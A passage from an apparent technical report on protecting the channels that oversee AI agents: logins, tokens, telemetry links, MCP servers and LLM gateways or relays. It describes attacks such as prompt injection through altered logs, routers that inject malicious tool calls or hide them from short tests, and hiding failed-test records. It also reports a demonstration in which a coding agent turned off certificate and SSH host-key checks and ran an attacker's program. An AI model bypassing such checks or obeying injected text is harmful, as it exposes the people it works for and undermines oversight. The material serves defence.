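But MD5 is broken, because people can construct two different messages with the same hash. The attacker tries to log in with any password and holds back the gateway's request. They work out two pieces of filler that will make a rejection and an acceptance produce the same hash. They add the rejection's filler to the request, in a field that the server copies into its reply, and let the request through. The server rejects the password and calculates the checksum. MD5 processes a message from beginning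 to end, and by the time it reaches the secret, it is in the same internal state for both versions. The checksum on the rejection is therefore also correct for the acceptance. The attacker sends the acceptance to the gateway with that checksum, and the gateway lets them in.

Multi-factor login doesn't prevent this, because the attacker replaces the server's final answer, whatever it was. According to the researchers' website, Blast-RADIUS, the computation took three to six minutes on processors that were seven to ten years old. Gateways usually time out after 30 to 60 seconds, but the researchers expected better hardware to make the attack tens or hundreds of times faster. They estimated that computers rented for around $50 an hour would be more powerful than the ones they had used. A shorter time limit is therefore a poor defence.

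If an operator's console is behind a VPN, a forged RADIUS acceptance gets the attacker into the company's network, but they would still need to log in to the console. The danger is greater if the console's server itself uses RADIUS to check administrators, because the attacker could then log in as one of them.

The fix uses a second checksum, the Message-Authenticator, which the attacker can't forge. It covers the whole message but had long been optional. Updated software includes it in every request and reply. Administrators can also make both sides discard messages without it, but old equipment that can't produce it will then stop working. If requests go directly from the gateway to the central server, updating the server is enough to stop the attack. The longer-term solution is to send RADIUS messages inside TLS.

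*Deprecating Insecure Practices in RADIUS* (DeKok, 2026), still a draft in July, sets out these rules. It makes TLS or similar protection mandatory outside secure networks, but DeKok expects the old form of RADIUS to remain in wide use for many years. To accommodate old equipment, the draft also recommends that the settings requiring the Message-Authenticator be off by default, so an administrator who has installed the patch should check those settings. New designs have less need to accommodate old equipment, and *RADIUS-Assisted Companion PSK Discovery* (2026), an October proposal for Wi-Fi networks, requires the Message-Authenticator in both directions.

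If a company has kept detailed logs from both the central server and the gateway, it can look for past attacks by searching for logins that the server rejected but the gateway accepted.

### What a passkey signs

A passkey is a key pair that the operator's phone, laptop or hardware security key creates for one website. The website stores the public key. At each login, the console sends a fresh random challenge, the operator unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device returns a signature. In simplified notation, this is

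signature = sign(private key, hash(site name) ‖ hash(challenge ‖ page address))

The browser fills in the page address from the connection it has made, so neither the operator nor the web page can change it.

If the operator follows the link to console-example.com again, the attacker's machine fetches a challenge from the real console and passes it on. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to console-example.com and finds none, so the login fails even if the operator doesn't notice the hyphen. If the operator had somehow created a passkey for the look-alike site, its signature would contain the wrong name and come from a key that isn't registered with the real console.

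The console has to check the page address as well as the site name, because a company can create passkeys that work on every site under example.com. An attacker who took over a forgotten page at old-shop.example.com could then obtain a signature with the right site name but the wrong page address.

The current US standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), defines phishing resistance as the ability of a login protocol to keep secrets and valid login responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. The definition applies however the person reached the impostor. The standard excludes any method in which people type in a code. It accepts logins bound to the name of the site, as with passkeys, or to the particular connection, as with mutual TLS.

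Passkeys are weaker than mutual TLS against an attacker who diverts the operator's traffic and has a trusted certificate for console.example.com. The browser accepts the certificate as proof that it has reached the right site, so the device signs the challenge with the right passkey. The attacker forwards the signature to the real console and receives the session token. The Softaculous hijacker had a certificate that would have allowed this, and anyone who had installed a hostile root certificate on the laptop could create one. Mutual TLS stops this attacker because the laptop's signature works on only one connection. NIST considers binding to the connection more secure for this reason, but a product can rely on the site's name alone and still count as phishing-resistant.

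An invalid certificate is less useful to the attacker than a valid one. Chrome refuses to use a passkey on a page with a certificate error, even if the user clicked through the warning. In the Forest Blizzard attacks, that would have blocked a new passkey login but not protected someone already logged in, because the browser would still have sent the existing session cookie.

Attackers can also avoid the passkey if the console still accepts a password and a code, because a look-alike site can hide the passkey option and ask for those instead. A company that introduces passkeys for its operators should remove the weaker methods, including from account recovery, and give each operator a spare key so that a lost phone doesn't lock them out. Device-code phishing still works against passkeys, because the victim logs in at the genuine site. The change to passkeys also gives criminals a pretext.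 *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used messages about passkeys to get into accounts and then gave themselves a lasting way to pass multi-factor checks.

Many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices through a cloud account. This makes losing a phone much less of a problem, but the keys are only as safe as that account. NIST's highest level of login security requires keys that can't leave their hardware. For the few people who can approve a release or stop an agent, a hardware key seems worth the extra trouble.

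### Tokens that need a private key

A passkey protects the login, but the session token issued afterwards is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. A sender-constrained token works only with a private key that the rightful client holds. Two internet standards describe how to build sender-constrained tokens for programs that use OAuth, a common system for issuing access tokens.

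RFC 8705 relies on mutual TLS. The token contains a hash of the client's certificate, and when a program presents the token, the server checks that the certificate on the current connection has the same hash. A thief who has the token but not the certificate's private key can't pass this check.

RFC 9449, known as DPoP, ties a token to a key pair that the client creates itself, without a client certificate. The token contains a hash of the public key. With every request, the client sends a short signed proof that includes the request's type and destination address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. A thief can't sign new proofs, and a server that stores the unique numbers will reject a reused proof. The proof doesn't cover the request's contents, so an intermediary with a trusted certificate could hold back the operator's request, change "refuse" to "approve", and forward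 it with the original proof.

Device-bound session credentials do something similar for browser cookies. The browser creates a key pair when the session begins, preferably in the laptop's security chip, and the website issues a cookie that lasts only minutes. To renew the cookie, the browser must sign a challenge with the private key. Chrome for Windows gained support in spring 2026, as The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) and Okta note. Each website must also add support, and few have had time.

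None of the three token methods protects a relayed login. If an operator enters a password and a code on a look-alike site, the attacker's machine uses them to log in to the console and can supply its own key. The console then issues a token that works only for the attacker. The table shows each measure on its own and assumes that operators log in with a password and a code unless the measure covers login.

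| Measure | Look-alike site | Intermediary with a trusted certificate | Thief who replays a token later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Mutual TLS on every connection | Stops it from acting as the operator | Stops it from acting as the operator | Stops it, unless the thief also has a valid client certificate |
| Certificate-bound token (RFC 8705) | Stops it only if the login server rejects unknown certificates | Stops it only if the login server rejects unknown certificates | Stops it |
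| DPoP token (RFC 9449) | Doesn't protect the login | Doesn't protect the login, and the intermediary can alter requests | Stops it |
| Device-bound browser session | Doesn't protect the login | Doesn't stop it | Stops it once the short-lived cookie expires |

A passkey and a device-bound session work well together and require little from the operator. They don't stop an intermediary that has a trusted certificate. Such attackers are rare, but they have appeared several times in recent years. If people open the console only on managed laptops, the company can add mutual TLS, so that a client certificate identifies the laptop and the passkey identifies the person. Client certificates are harder to manage on personal phones, so a company may reasonably let operators read alerts on a phone but approve releases only from a managed laptop.

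No measure in the table stops malware that is still running on the operator's laptop. The malware can't copy a key out of a security chip, but it may be able to send requests through the operator's browser while the session is open.

### Recovering a stolen account

Changing the password, usually the first response to a theft, may leave the attacker logged in, because most systems check the password only when a session begins. Some services end all other sessions when the password changes and others don't, so the company should find out in advance what its console does. In the campaign that began with search results and adverts, Microsoft saw the attacker replay stolen tokens on a schedule, which maintained access until somebody revoked the session.

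A rogue device is harder to remove. The devices that phishers registered in November received their own long-lived tokens. ThreatRoundup explains that these tokens came from the phished login, not the password, so they remain valid after a password reset. Deleting the device cancels them.

The order matters because an attacker who still has one kind of access can use it to restore another. If the company ends the sessions but leaves a rogue device in place, the device can request new tokens. If it deletes the device while a session is open, the attacker may register another. A sensible order is:

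1. Suspend the account, or at least its power to approve releases and change settings. Make sure another operator can still stop the agent.
2. If malware may be responsible, move the operator to a clean computer. Otherwise the infostealer will collect the new credentials too.
3. Delete every device, passkey and authenticator app that the operator doesn't recognise.
4. Revoke all sessions and the longer-lived tokens that can renew them.
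5. Change the password and enrol a new passkey, in person or over a connection that the company already trusts.
6. Replace the API keys and other secrets that the account could read, starting with any that can change what an agent may do.
7. Restore the account, after reviewing the approvals, settings and inbox rules that date from the period of the theft.

If the company can't suspend the account, it should revoke the sessions both before and after deleting the devices.

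Replacing a stolen API key can interrupt the agent that uses it. The company can avoid this by issuing the new key and moving the agent over before it cancels the old one, but this gives the thief a little more time. If the key can alter permissions or delete logs, it is safer to cancel it at once, despite the interruption.

Revocation may also take effect late. Some tokens carry a signed list of permissions, which a server can check without consulting a central database. This makes the service faster, but if the server never checks the database, a cancelled token works until it expires. A console's access tokens should therefore last only minutes, and the console should check the central database before it accepts an approval or a change of settings. Approvals will then stop when the database is unavailable, so the stop command needs a route that doesn't depend on it.

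## Links between machines: telemetry, agent connections and automated clients

Nobody watches a machine link, so the program's code or settings determine how it responds to a wrong certificate. Almost everything the operator sees in the console arrives over these links.

### What the links carry

While the shop's agent works on the checkout page, it produces telemetry, which is a record of the commands it ran, its test results and any errors. It typically sends this telemetry to a collector, a program that gathers records from many sources and forwards them to the console. A collector can also change the records. OpenTelemetry's *Configuration*, which documents a widely used open-source collector, shows how to delete chosen fields and drop log messages below a given severity. Companies do this to save money and keep customer data out of the console, but whoever controls the collector can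 use the same features to remove the record of every failed test. The collector can also load its settings from a web address, and if that address uses plain HTTP, an attacker on the network path can supply different settings.

Alerts often leave the console by webhook. Many chat services give each webhook a secret address, and anyone who knows it can post to the channel. An attacker who reads the address from an unprotected connection can post false alerts, perhaps with a link to a look-alike login page. Signing alerts with a shared secret prevents this only if the receiving program checks the signature. The console should sign the time as well as the alert, so that the program can reject old alerts that an attacker resends.

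Some engineers query their monitoring tools through an AI assistant. They might ask why last night's deployment failed, and the assistant fetches the records and writes an explanation. If an attacker alters the records in transit, the explanation will probably be wrong. The attacker can also add instructions to the records, which is a form of prompt injection, because the altered text becomes part of the model's input.

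### The defaults in OpenTelemetry

Many monitoring products accept records in the format of OpenTelemetry, the project behind that collector. By default, a program that uses OpenTelemetry sends its records unencrypted to an address on its own computer, which is reasonable because they don't cross a network. But if somebody moves the collector to another machine and changes only the machine's name in the address, the address still begins with "http". The records then cross the network unencrypted, along with any API key the program sends with them. One of the examples in the OpenTelemetry specification sends everything to a host called "collector" over plain HTTP.

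Programs can also send records by gRPC, a different protocol with its own encryption setting. Encryption is on by default, but an address that begins with "http://" overrides the setting, so an administrator who checked only the setting would wrongly conclude that the link was encrypted. Client certificates have no default, so mutual TLS is off until someone sets it up.

On the receiving side, the collector does not require authentication by default. OpenTelemetry's *Collector configuration best practices* advises users to add both encryption and authentication. According to the same guide, the collector has listened only on its own machine by default since version 0.110.0, whereas earlier versions accepted connections on every network address. The new default is safer, but a collector that serves other machines still has to listen on the network. Alloy, a related product from Grafana Labs,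 still listens on every address by default once users enable its gRPC receiver, and authentication is optional there too.

The collector's outgoing connections are safer. They use TLS unless someone turns it off, according to Splunk's *Configure TLS*. The defaults are therefore sensible for one computer, but a company that adds a second has to secure the link between them itself.

### What the MCP studies measured

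There seem to be no large public studies of how well companies protect their telemetry links. Among similar connections, the best measured are those that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools, which Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools such as "search the error log", and an AI application connects to it as a client. Some servers run on the user's computer, and others are on the network. The protocol's first version didn't require remote servers to authenticate anyone. Later versions explain how to do so with OAuth, but authentication is still optional. MCP servers offer everything from maps to customer databases, so they aren't a sample of oversight tools.

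*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026) reports how many of these servers check who is connecting. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without credentials, 2,312 (29%) relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

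The 40.55% figure may overstate the risk, because most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was an internal customer database, put online without a login, that exposed more than 5,000 records. The study also counted network addresses, not organisations. When the researchers checked 1,118 of the OAuth servers by hand, they discarded 387 as duplicates, so the share among distinct services could be quite different.

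They then tested the OAuth logins of 119 servers. The AI application first registers with the login server and gives a return address. The user approves access in a browser, the login server sends a one-time code to the return address, and the application exchanges the code for an access token. Every server had at least one flaw, with 325 in total. On 114 servers, anyone could register an application with any return address. An attacker could register their own address, send the user a link to the genuine approval page, and receive the code when the user approved. One of these servers, the closest in the study to an oversight tool, gave AI coding tools access to an application's error-monitoring data. The approval pages of 72 servers didn't show the return address, so users couldn't spot a wrong one.

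The researchers also found that 81 servers failed to enforce PKCE, which protects the code against interception. With PKCE, the application creates a secret and sends only its hash with the approval request. It must then reveal the secret to redeem the code, so someone who has intercepted only the code can't use it. PKCE wouldn't stop the attack with the false return address, because the attacker starts that login and knows the secret.

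Every server tested had a flaw, but the researchers could test only those of the 2,428 OAuth servers that let applications register automatically. They had to leave out 316 with strict corporate access controls, which are probably among the better protected.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an August assessment, confirmed 640 servers from eleven sources and tested 414 of them. It found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, but this includes servers that used API keys or fixed tokens. The equivalent figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. Padilla also left out servers that demanded a login at first contact, which probably raises the share. The one round that counted servers needing no credentials at all found 106 out of 464, or 22.8%. That is well below 40.55%, but the two samples came from different sources, so the difference isn't evidence that security improved between the studies.

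Padilla also counted 687 tools whose names and descriptions suggested that they would run commands on the server without credentials. Three days later, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared. If a hosting platform lets a new customer take over an abandoned server's name, an agent that still has the old address will receive a valid certificate when it connects and may send its API key to the new customer.

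### Missing authentication and interception

Neither study measured interception. Zhou and colleagues assumed that TLS was intact, and Padilla considered only attackers who connect to a server directly. A server without authentication accepts requests from anyone who can reach it, so an attacker doesn't need to be on the network path. Interception instead exploits a client that doesn't verify which server it has reached.

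A link can have either weakness or both. The table shows how each case affects the records that the shop's agent sends to its collector.

| Agent checks the collector's certificate | Collector checks the agent by | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | API key or client certificate | Delay or discard records from a position on the path |
| Yes | Nothing | Delay or discard records from the path, and send false ones from anywhere that can reach the collector |
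| No | Client certificate | Pose as the collector and read the records, but not pass altered ones to the real collector |
| No | API key | Read and alter the records, and copy the key for later use |
| No | Nothing | Read and alter the records, and send false ones without staying on the path |

If an attacker can only send false records, the real ones still arrive. The console would then show both a passed test and a failed one for version 2.4, and a careful operator would ask why. Intercepting the link as well lets the attacker copy the style of the genuine records, hold back the failure and send a pass in its place.

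### Programs that accept any certificate

Most modern software libraries check certificates by default, so a program that accepts a bad one usually does so because somebody changed the default. Often a developer turns off the checks to test against a server with a self-signed certificate, and the finished product ships with the same setting. The developer could instead make the test machine trust that server's certificate and leave the checks on. OpenTelemetry's collector has a setting that keeps the encryption but skips the certificate checks. According to starkross' *OTEL-032*, a rule in a configuration checker, this setting produces an "encrypted connection to anyone who can intercept the traffic".

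Other developers write their own check and leave part of it out. In *Okara*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often Android apps fail in these ways. They collected popular apps from Google Play and the Chinese store AppChina, in the versions available in March 2025. Their software opened each app, tapped around at random, and sent the app's traffic through a machine that presented bad certificates. Some certificates came from an authority the phone didn't trust, and others came from a trusted authority but were for a different website. An app counted as vulnerable if it accepted either kind.

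Of the 37,349 apps tested successfully, 8,374 (22.4%) were vulnerable. The rate was 39.4% for AppChina and only 3.2% for Google Play, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for either store. The true rates are probably higher, because random tapping misses parts of an app. In a trial on 100 apps, random tapping found between 58% and 74% of the apps that manual testing had shown to be vulnerable. Using a recent version of TLS did not prevent the problem, since 79% of the vulnerable connections used TLS 1.3.

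The most common mistakes were also the crudest. Many apps replaced the certificate check with an empty function that accepts every certificate, or used a name check that always passes. Others checked only the certificate's dates, or ran a proper check but ignored the error. Some skipped the check only in a debug mode. The researchers traced the faulty code in about half of the vulnerable apps and attributed 41% of it to outside libraries, so a developer can ship the flaw without writing it. In several apps, code that looked correct relied on the system's default name check, which another part of the same app had replaced with one that always passes.

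Yang and colleagues examined 100 popular vulnerable apps by hand and found at least one vulnerable telemetry connection in 61 of them, more than for any other type of traffic. Telemetry made up 27.7% of the vulnerable connections in these apps. The percentages for all types add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the total, although the paper treats them as failure rates for each type.

The flaws also last a long time. The researchers tested old versions of 100 vulnerable apps, going back up to five years, and found that the median app had been vulnerable for 1,384 days. Developers fixed the problem in only 13% of the apps, and some later reintroduced it. The researchers emailed the developers of 726 apps and had received no replies by the time they submitted the paper.

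These percentages don't apply to agents and collectors, which mostly run on other systems with other libraries. But an oversight tool's phone app is the kind of program the study tested, and an operator can't easily tell whether the app checks certificates properly.

### An agent that ignored the warnings

An AI agent can introduce the same weakness while it works by turning off a check that its developers left on. Nico Nußer, who tests companies' security at HvS Consulting, demonstrated this with OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Man-in-the-middle attacks on AI agents in practice* (2026). In the demonstration, the attacker controls the network path, lets traffic to OpenAI through so that the agent keeps working, and redirects everything else.

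Nußer asked the agent for a weather forecast. Its web request reached a page with false setup instructions, and the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's program even though the certificate was invalid. In another test, the agent tried to fetch code from a server impersonating GitHub. It correctly suggested that interception might explain the invalid certificate, then proposed trying again without checking the certificate. It also connected to an SSH server whose host key had changed, after turning off the check that would have blocked the connection.

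The demonstration covered only one agent, with settings that let it run commands and use the network without asking anyone. Nußer doesn't report how often the agent behaved safely, and warns that the risk isn't the same in more restricted setups. OpenAI reproduced and confirmed the problem. By March, Codex was getting weather forecasts through OpenAI's own search tool, which blocked the first attack, but Nußer found that it still tended to ignore bad certificates when it ran commands to download files. Nußer says OpenAI is still improving its models' safety and default restrictions. Newer models may behave differently, but a company would need to test them before relying on that.

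The agent's activity records are at less risk from this behaviour if a separate program sends them. The model then has no part in the certificate check, unless it has permission to edit that program's settings. An agent with that permission could weaken the link's security while trying to fix an unrelated connection error.

### Securing machine links

A company can give each program its own certificate and use mutual TLS on every machine link. Engineers call this workload identity, and the open standard SPIFFE describes one way to do it. A small helper on each machine uses the operating system or hosting platform to identify the program requesting a certificate, then checks the result against a list the company maintains. If they match, an internal authority issues a certificate that names the program, for example "checkout agent", and the helper renews it automatically. The certificate may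 last only an hour, so a stolen private key soon becomes useless, unlike a typical API key. If a receiving service can't handle client certificates, sender-constrained tokens are the next best option.

This replaces many long-lived secrets with one authority that the company has to protect. If the authority fails, certificates begin to expire within the hour and records stop arriving, so it needs a backup and monitoring. Workload identity also doesn't protect against an intruder who takes over the agent, because the helper will keep issuing certificates to the hijacked program. A company with one agent and one collector may only need to install two certificates by hand and automate their renewal.

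Certificate checks are harder to bypass when a separate program performs them. The agent can send its records to a small relay on the same machine, which opens the TLS connection to the collector and checks its certificate. OpenTelemetry sends records to an unencrypted local address by default, which suits this arrangement. The agent must not be able to change the relay's settings, and a firewall must block all of the agent's other network connections. The relay handles the records unencrypted, so it needs as much protection as the collector.

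The same method is harder to apply to an agent's general web traffic. A proxy that only forwards encrypted connections can't check the server's certificate, because TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate during the handshake. To enforce the check, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which makes it a gateway with its own risks.

A forwarding proxy can still restrict the agent to a list of approved destinations. The shop's agent might need only the collector, the console, the AI provider and a few sources of code. In Nußer's demonstration, such a list could have stopped the attacker's program from connecting back to the attacker. It wouldn't have stopped an attacker from impersonating a site on the list, so the certificate checks are still necessary. Someone has to maintain the list. Many agents also need a site such as GitHub, which hosts files from strangers as well as the company's own code.

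Finally, the company should test that its programs refuse bad certificates. It could start with the two kinds that Yang and colleagues used, then add an expired certificate and a changed SSH host key. It should test every connection separately, since most of the vulnerable apps also made safe connections, and use the same settings as the live system, in case a debug mode hides the fault. Fixed flaws can return, so the company should repeat the test with every release. To pass, a program must send no records or credentials after the check fails, and must report the failure to somebody. An agent may behave differently from one run to the next, so it needs several attempts at each test, with a task that it can't finish unless it ignores the warning.

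## Gateways and relays that read the traffic by design

A proxy that checks certificates on an agent's behalf has to decrypt the agent's traffic. Many companies already run an intermediary that decrypts traffic, usually for other reasons. An AI gateway decrypts each request to an AI service and forwards it over a second connection. It can read everything a man in the middle could, but the company or its staff installed it deliberately.

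### One request, two valid connections

Suppose the shop's agent sends its requests to gateway.example.com instead of directly to the company that runs its AI model. The agent opens a TLS connection to the gateway, which presents a genuine certificate for that name. The gateway decrypts the request, picks a provider and an account, and swaps the agent's key for the provider's. It then opens a separate TLS connection to the provider, checks the provider's certificate and sends the request on. The gateway decrypts the reply and re-encrypts it for the agent.

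Both connections pass every check in the TLS handshake. The gateway shares one key with the agent and another with the provider, like the attacker in the Diffie–Hellman example, but it doesn't need to deceive anyone because the agent connected to it by name. TLS proves which machine is at the other end of a connection, but not what that machine did to a message before passing it on.

A model's reply to an agent often contains both text for people to read and tool calls, which are structured instructions such as a command to run. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent acts on the tool calls and can't check that they came from the model. If a gateway changed a tool call and left the text alone, an operator who read only the text wouldn't notice the change.

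Mutual TLS doesn't solve this, because the agent's signature is valid only on its connection to the gateway. The provider can't use that signature to check what the agent originally asked.

### Why companies use gateways

A gateway lets a company reach several AI providers through one address, keep its provider keys in one place, set spending limits and switch providers when one fails. The agent holds only a gateway key, which the company can cancel without changing its provider accounts. Some people use gateways run by strangers, often called relays or routers, because they are cheaper or a provider doesn't serve their region. Luo and colleagues found that 23 of 25 popular agents and chat programs let users enter their own key or gateway address. This shows how easily people can add a gateway, but it doesn't measure how many people do so.

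Some oversight also depends on reading traffic from the middle. A monitoring proxy records every request and reply that passes through it, so its records don't depend on what the agent reports about itself. It can also hold a risky tool call until an operator approves it, or remove customer data from a prompt. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) treats added policy text and redaction as normal behaviour that a tamper-detection scheme has to allow. Removing every intermediary would make tampering harder, but it could also make the agent harder to supervise.

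A gateway is an attractive target because one program handles everybody's keys and prompts. In October 2026, an attacker got malware into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to a configuration file that the company had published by mistake in May. The company removed the file but didn't revoke the key in it. The attacker used that key to take over the project's code repositories and release a version that stole credentials. People downloaded it about 49,000 times, and within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach. This malware didn't alter the models' replies, but malicious code inside a gateway could.

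### Inspection appliances

Corporate inspection appliances decrypt employees' web traffic to look for malware and leaked documents. When an operator's browser requests console.example.com, the appliance creates a certificate in that name. The browser accepts it because the company has installed the appliance's root certificate on the operator's laptop. The appliance then makes its own connection to the console.

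From then on, the browser can't check the console's real certificate and relies on the appliance to do it. If the appliance accepts bad certificates, an attacker between it and the console can read the traffic of every operator in the office, and none of them will see a warning.

In 2015, researchers found that Lenovo had sold laptops with an advertising program called Superfish, which intercepted web traffic using the same root certificate and private key on every machine. Anyone who extracted the key from one laptop could impersonate websites to the others.

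In the best-known measurement of TLS interception, published in 2017, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues looked for connections in which the browser named in the web request didn't match the style of the TLS handshake, a sign that another program had made the connection. They found signs of interception in 4% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6% of those to a group of shopping sites and 11% of US connections to Cloudflare. Interception had weakened the security of 97% of the intercepted connections to Firefox's servers, 32% of the intercepted connections to the shopping sites and 54% of those to Cloudflare. The researchers also tested appliances and antivirus programs directly. Nearly all of them made connections less secure, and some didn't validate certificates properly.

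TLS and the products have changed a great deal since these figures were collected, so they don't show how an appliance on sale in 2026 would perform. But the browser still depends on the appliance's checks, so a company should test its appliance with bad certificates, as it would test an agent.

Exempting the approval console from inspection altogether is probably better. The operator's browser can then check the console's real certificate, and mutual TLS can work from the laptop to the console. With inspection on, a passkey login still succeeds, but the appliance then handles the session cookie. The exemption does mean the company can't scan what operators upload to the console.

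### What researchers found in 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how often router operators abuse their position. They bought access to 28 routers through Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. They then sent traffic containing bait credentials through the routers.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, summarise the results: nine routers injected malicious tool calls, two used tricks to avoid detection, and 18 abused credentials. Eight of the nine injecting routers were free and one was paid. Seventeen of the 18 that abused credentials touched the planted Amazon credentials, and the other emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. A stolen credential shows that somebody read it along the way, but not whether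 the thief was the router's owner, an intruder on the router or someone further along the path.

Short tests of a router are unreliable because it may tamper with traffic only under certain conditions. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one router changed instructions only after 50 earlier requests, and another did so only in sessions where the agent ran commands without human approval. A company that tested either router for an afternoon, with a person approving each command, could easily have concluded that it was safe.

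A trustworthy router can also pass traffic to a malicious one. A request may go through several routers, and the customer usually knows only the first. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people soon sent traffic through them. The decoys carried 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, Codex ran without step-by-step approval, so nobody would have reviewed an altered command before it ran. The sessions came from people using leaked or unofficial access, so the share without approval may be much lower among ordinary companies.

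Even if the gateway is honest, the companies that run the models can leak what they receive. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake credentials to widely used AI services. At least three providers showed signs of a breach. OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, removed three providers in November and withdrew a "zero data retention" label from 125 of its routes to models. It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

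### The study of 20 relays

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) was more reassuring about injected code but found other problems. It tested 20 commercial relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. The researchers sent matching requests to the relays and the official services, then repeated most of the tests 11 to 18 days later.

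To look for injected code, the researchers asked for help with programming and software installation, then used software to flag suspicious packages, commands and web addresses in the answers. People reviewed each flagged answer and confirmed no injections in 3,332 responses. This would put the rate below 0.09% with 95% confidence if the responses were independent and the screening missed nothing, but responses from the same relay aren't independent, and nobody knows how much the screening missed.

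Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had disabled them. All 30 calls, 24 of them from one relay, were for a placeholder tool that did nothing. The official services returned no such calls, and none appeared in the second round. The relay may have dropped the restriction, the model may have ignored it, or the error may have arisen when the relay converted the reply to another format. An operator who disables a tool can't rely on a relay to enforce this, so the software that runs the tools has to reject the call itself.

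Five relays reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. One question counted as 36 tokens officially and 4,416 at two of the relays. A relay could produce such a surplus by adding hidden instructions to the prompt or by inflating the count. One of the five showed customers their balance precisely enough to confirm that it charged for the extra tokens. Hidden instructions would be worse for oversight, because they could change how an agent behaves without appearing in the agent's own records.

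The relays' answers to factual and reasoning questions also differed from the official ones. In the first round, the researchers flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. Some relays may have been using a cheaper model, but added instructions or different settings could also have changed the answers. With so few relays, the difference between the price groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

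### Why the two studies can't be combined

Combining the 20 relays with the 428 to calculate an overall rate would be a mistake, because neither sample was random and the two probably represent quite different parts of the market. Liu and colleagues took most of their routers from communities that share free access. Wu and colleagues chose services with public prices, an English website and payment by card or PayPal, and left out any that accepted only cryptocurrency.

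The tests also differed. Liu and colleagues planted credentials and looked for malicious changes to tool calls. Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless requests that contained no secrets. They ran no long working sessions and never executed the returned commands. A relay that waited for an unsupervised agent or a valuable password before attacking could have passed their test. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against pooling their rates with those from other studies.

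The later study's result of zero is also consistent with the earlier study. In the earlier study, 9 of 428 routers (2.1%) injected code, while the later study's 3,332 responses all came from 20 services. If 2.1% of such services injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none that did so about 65% of the time. The later study is better evidence about everyday reliability, and the earlier one shows that malicious routers exist. Neither study measures how likely a particular relay is to attack a given company.

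### The hidden proxy setting in LangSmith

People can also use a hostile gateway without choosing one. In June 2025, the security company Noma disclosed a flaw, already fixed, in the monitoring platform LangSmith. The platform let users test prompts on any compatible model by entering a server's address. Users could also share agents in a public library, and a shared agent kept the address its creator had entered.

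An attacker could therefore publish a useful-looking agent that sent its traffic to the attacker's own server. The Hacker News reported that anyone who tried the agent would have exposed their prompts, documents, images, voice recordings and API keys, including OpenAI keys. If they copied the agent into their company's workspace, the hidden setting came with it and kept leaking data. The server could presumably have changed the model's replies too.

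Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. LangSmith now warns users when they copy an agent that has its own proxy setting. The flaw affected only people who used such an agent, and The Hacker News doesn't mention any known victims.

As with OpenClaw's control page, a stranger could decide where the user's secrets went. A fixed list of permitted servers is again safer than a warning, though people who test new models will then need to ask for additions to the list. The company can also remove server addresses from any agents its staff import.

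### How AEGIS hides the traffic from its own host

Checks on the user's computer can catch some dishonest gateways. Software can block dangerous commands or have another model review them, but an altered tool call may look ordinary. Fu and colleagues tested four coding agents with 400 malicious samples, and without extra protection, none stopped any of the changes. Lists of permitted commands and model reviews helped only partly.

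*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a gateway whose owner can't read the traffic. Its central part runs in an enclave, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. Remote attestation lets a client check which program is in the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the program, called a measurement, and signs a statement containing the hash.

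The design works as follows:

1. The gateway's owner publishes the enclave program's source code and its expected measurement, signs them, and records them in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
2. The client reviews the code, builds the program from it and confirms that the measurement matches. The client then stores this value. These two steps are necessary only when the program changes.
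3. At the start of a session, a small helper program on the client's computer opens a TLS connection to the enclave and sends a fresh random number. The enclave returns signed evidence.
4. The helper checks the evidence. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing. Otherwise it releases the agent's request, which only the enclave can decrypt.
5. The enclave asks the host, meaning the ordinary part of the gateway, which provider and account to use. The host answers with names and the provider's key, but it can't supply a network address. The enclave takes the address from a fixed list inside the measured program.
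6. The enclave opens a TLS connection to the provider, forwards the body of the request unchanged, and returns the reply unchanged.
7. The host receives the number of tokens, the status and the response time, so that it can bill the customer.

The evidence in step 3 is, in simplified notation,

evidence = sign(hardware key, measurement ‖ random number ‖ hash(certificate))

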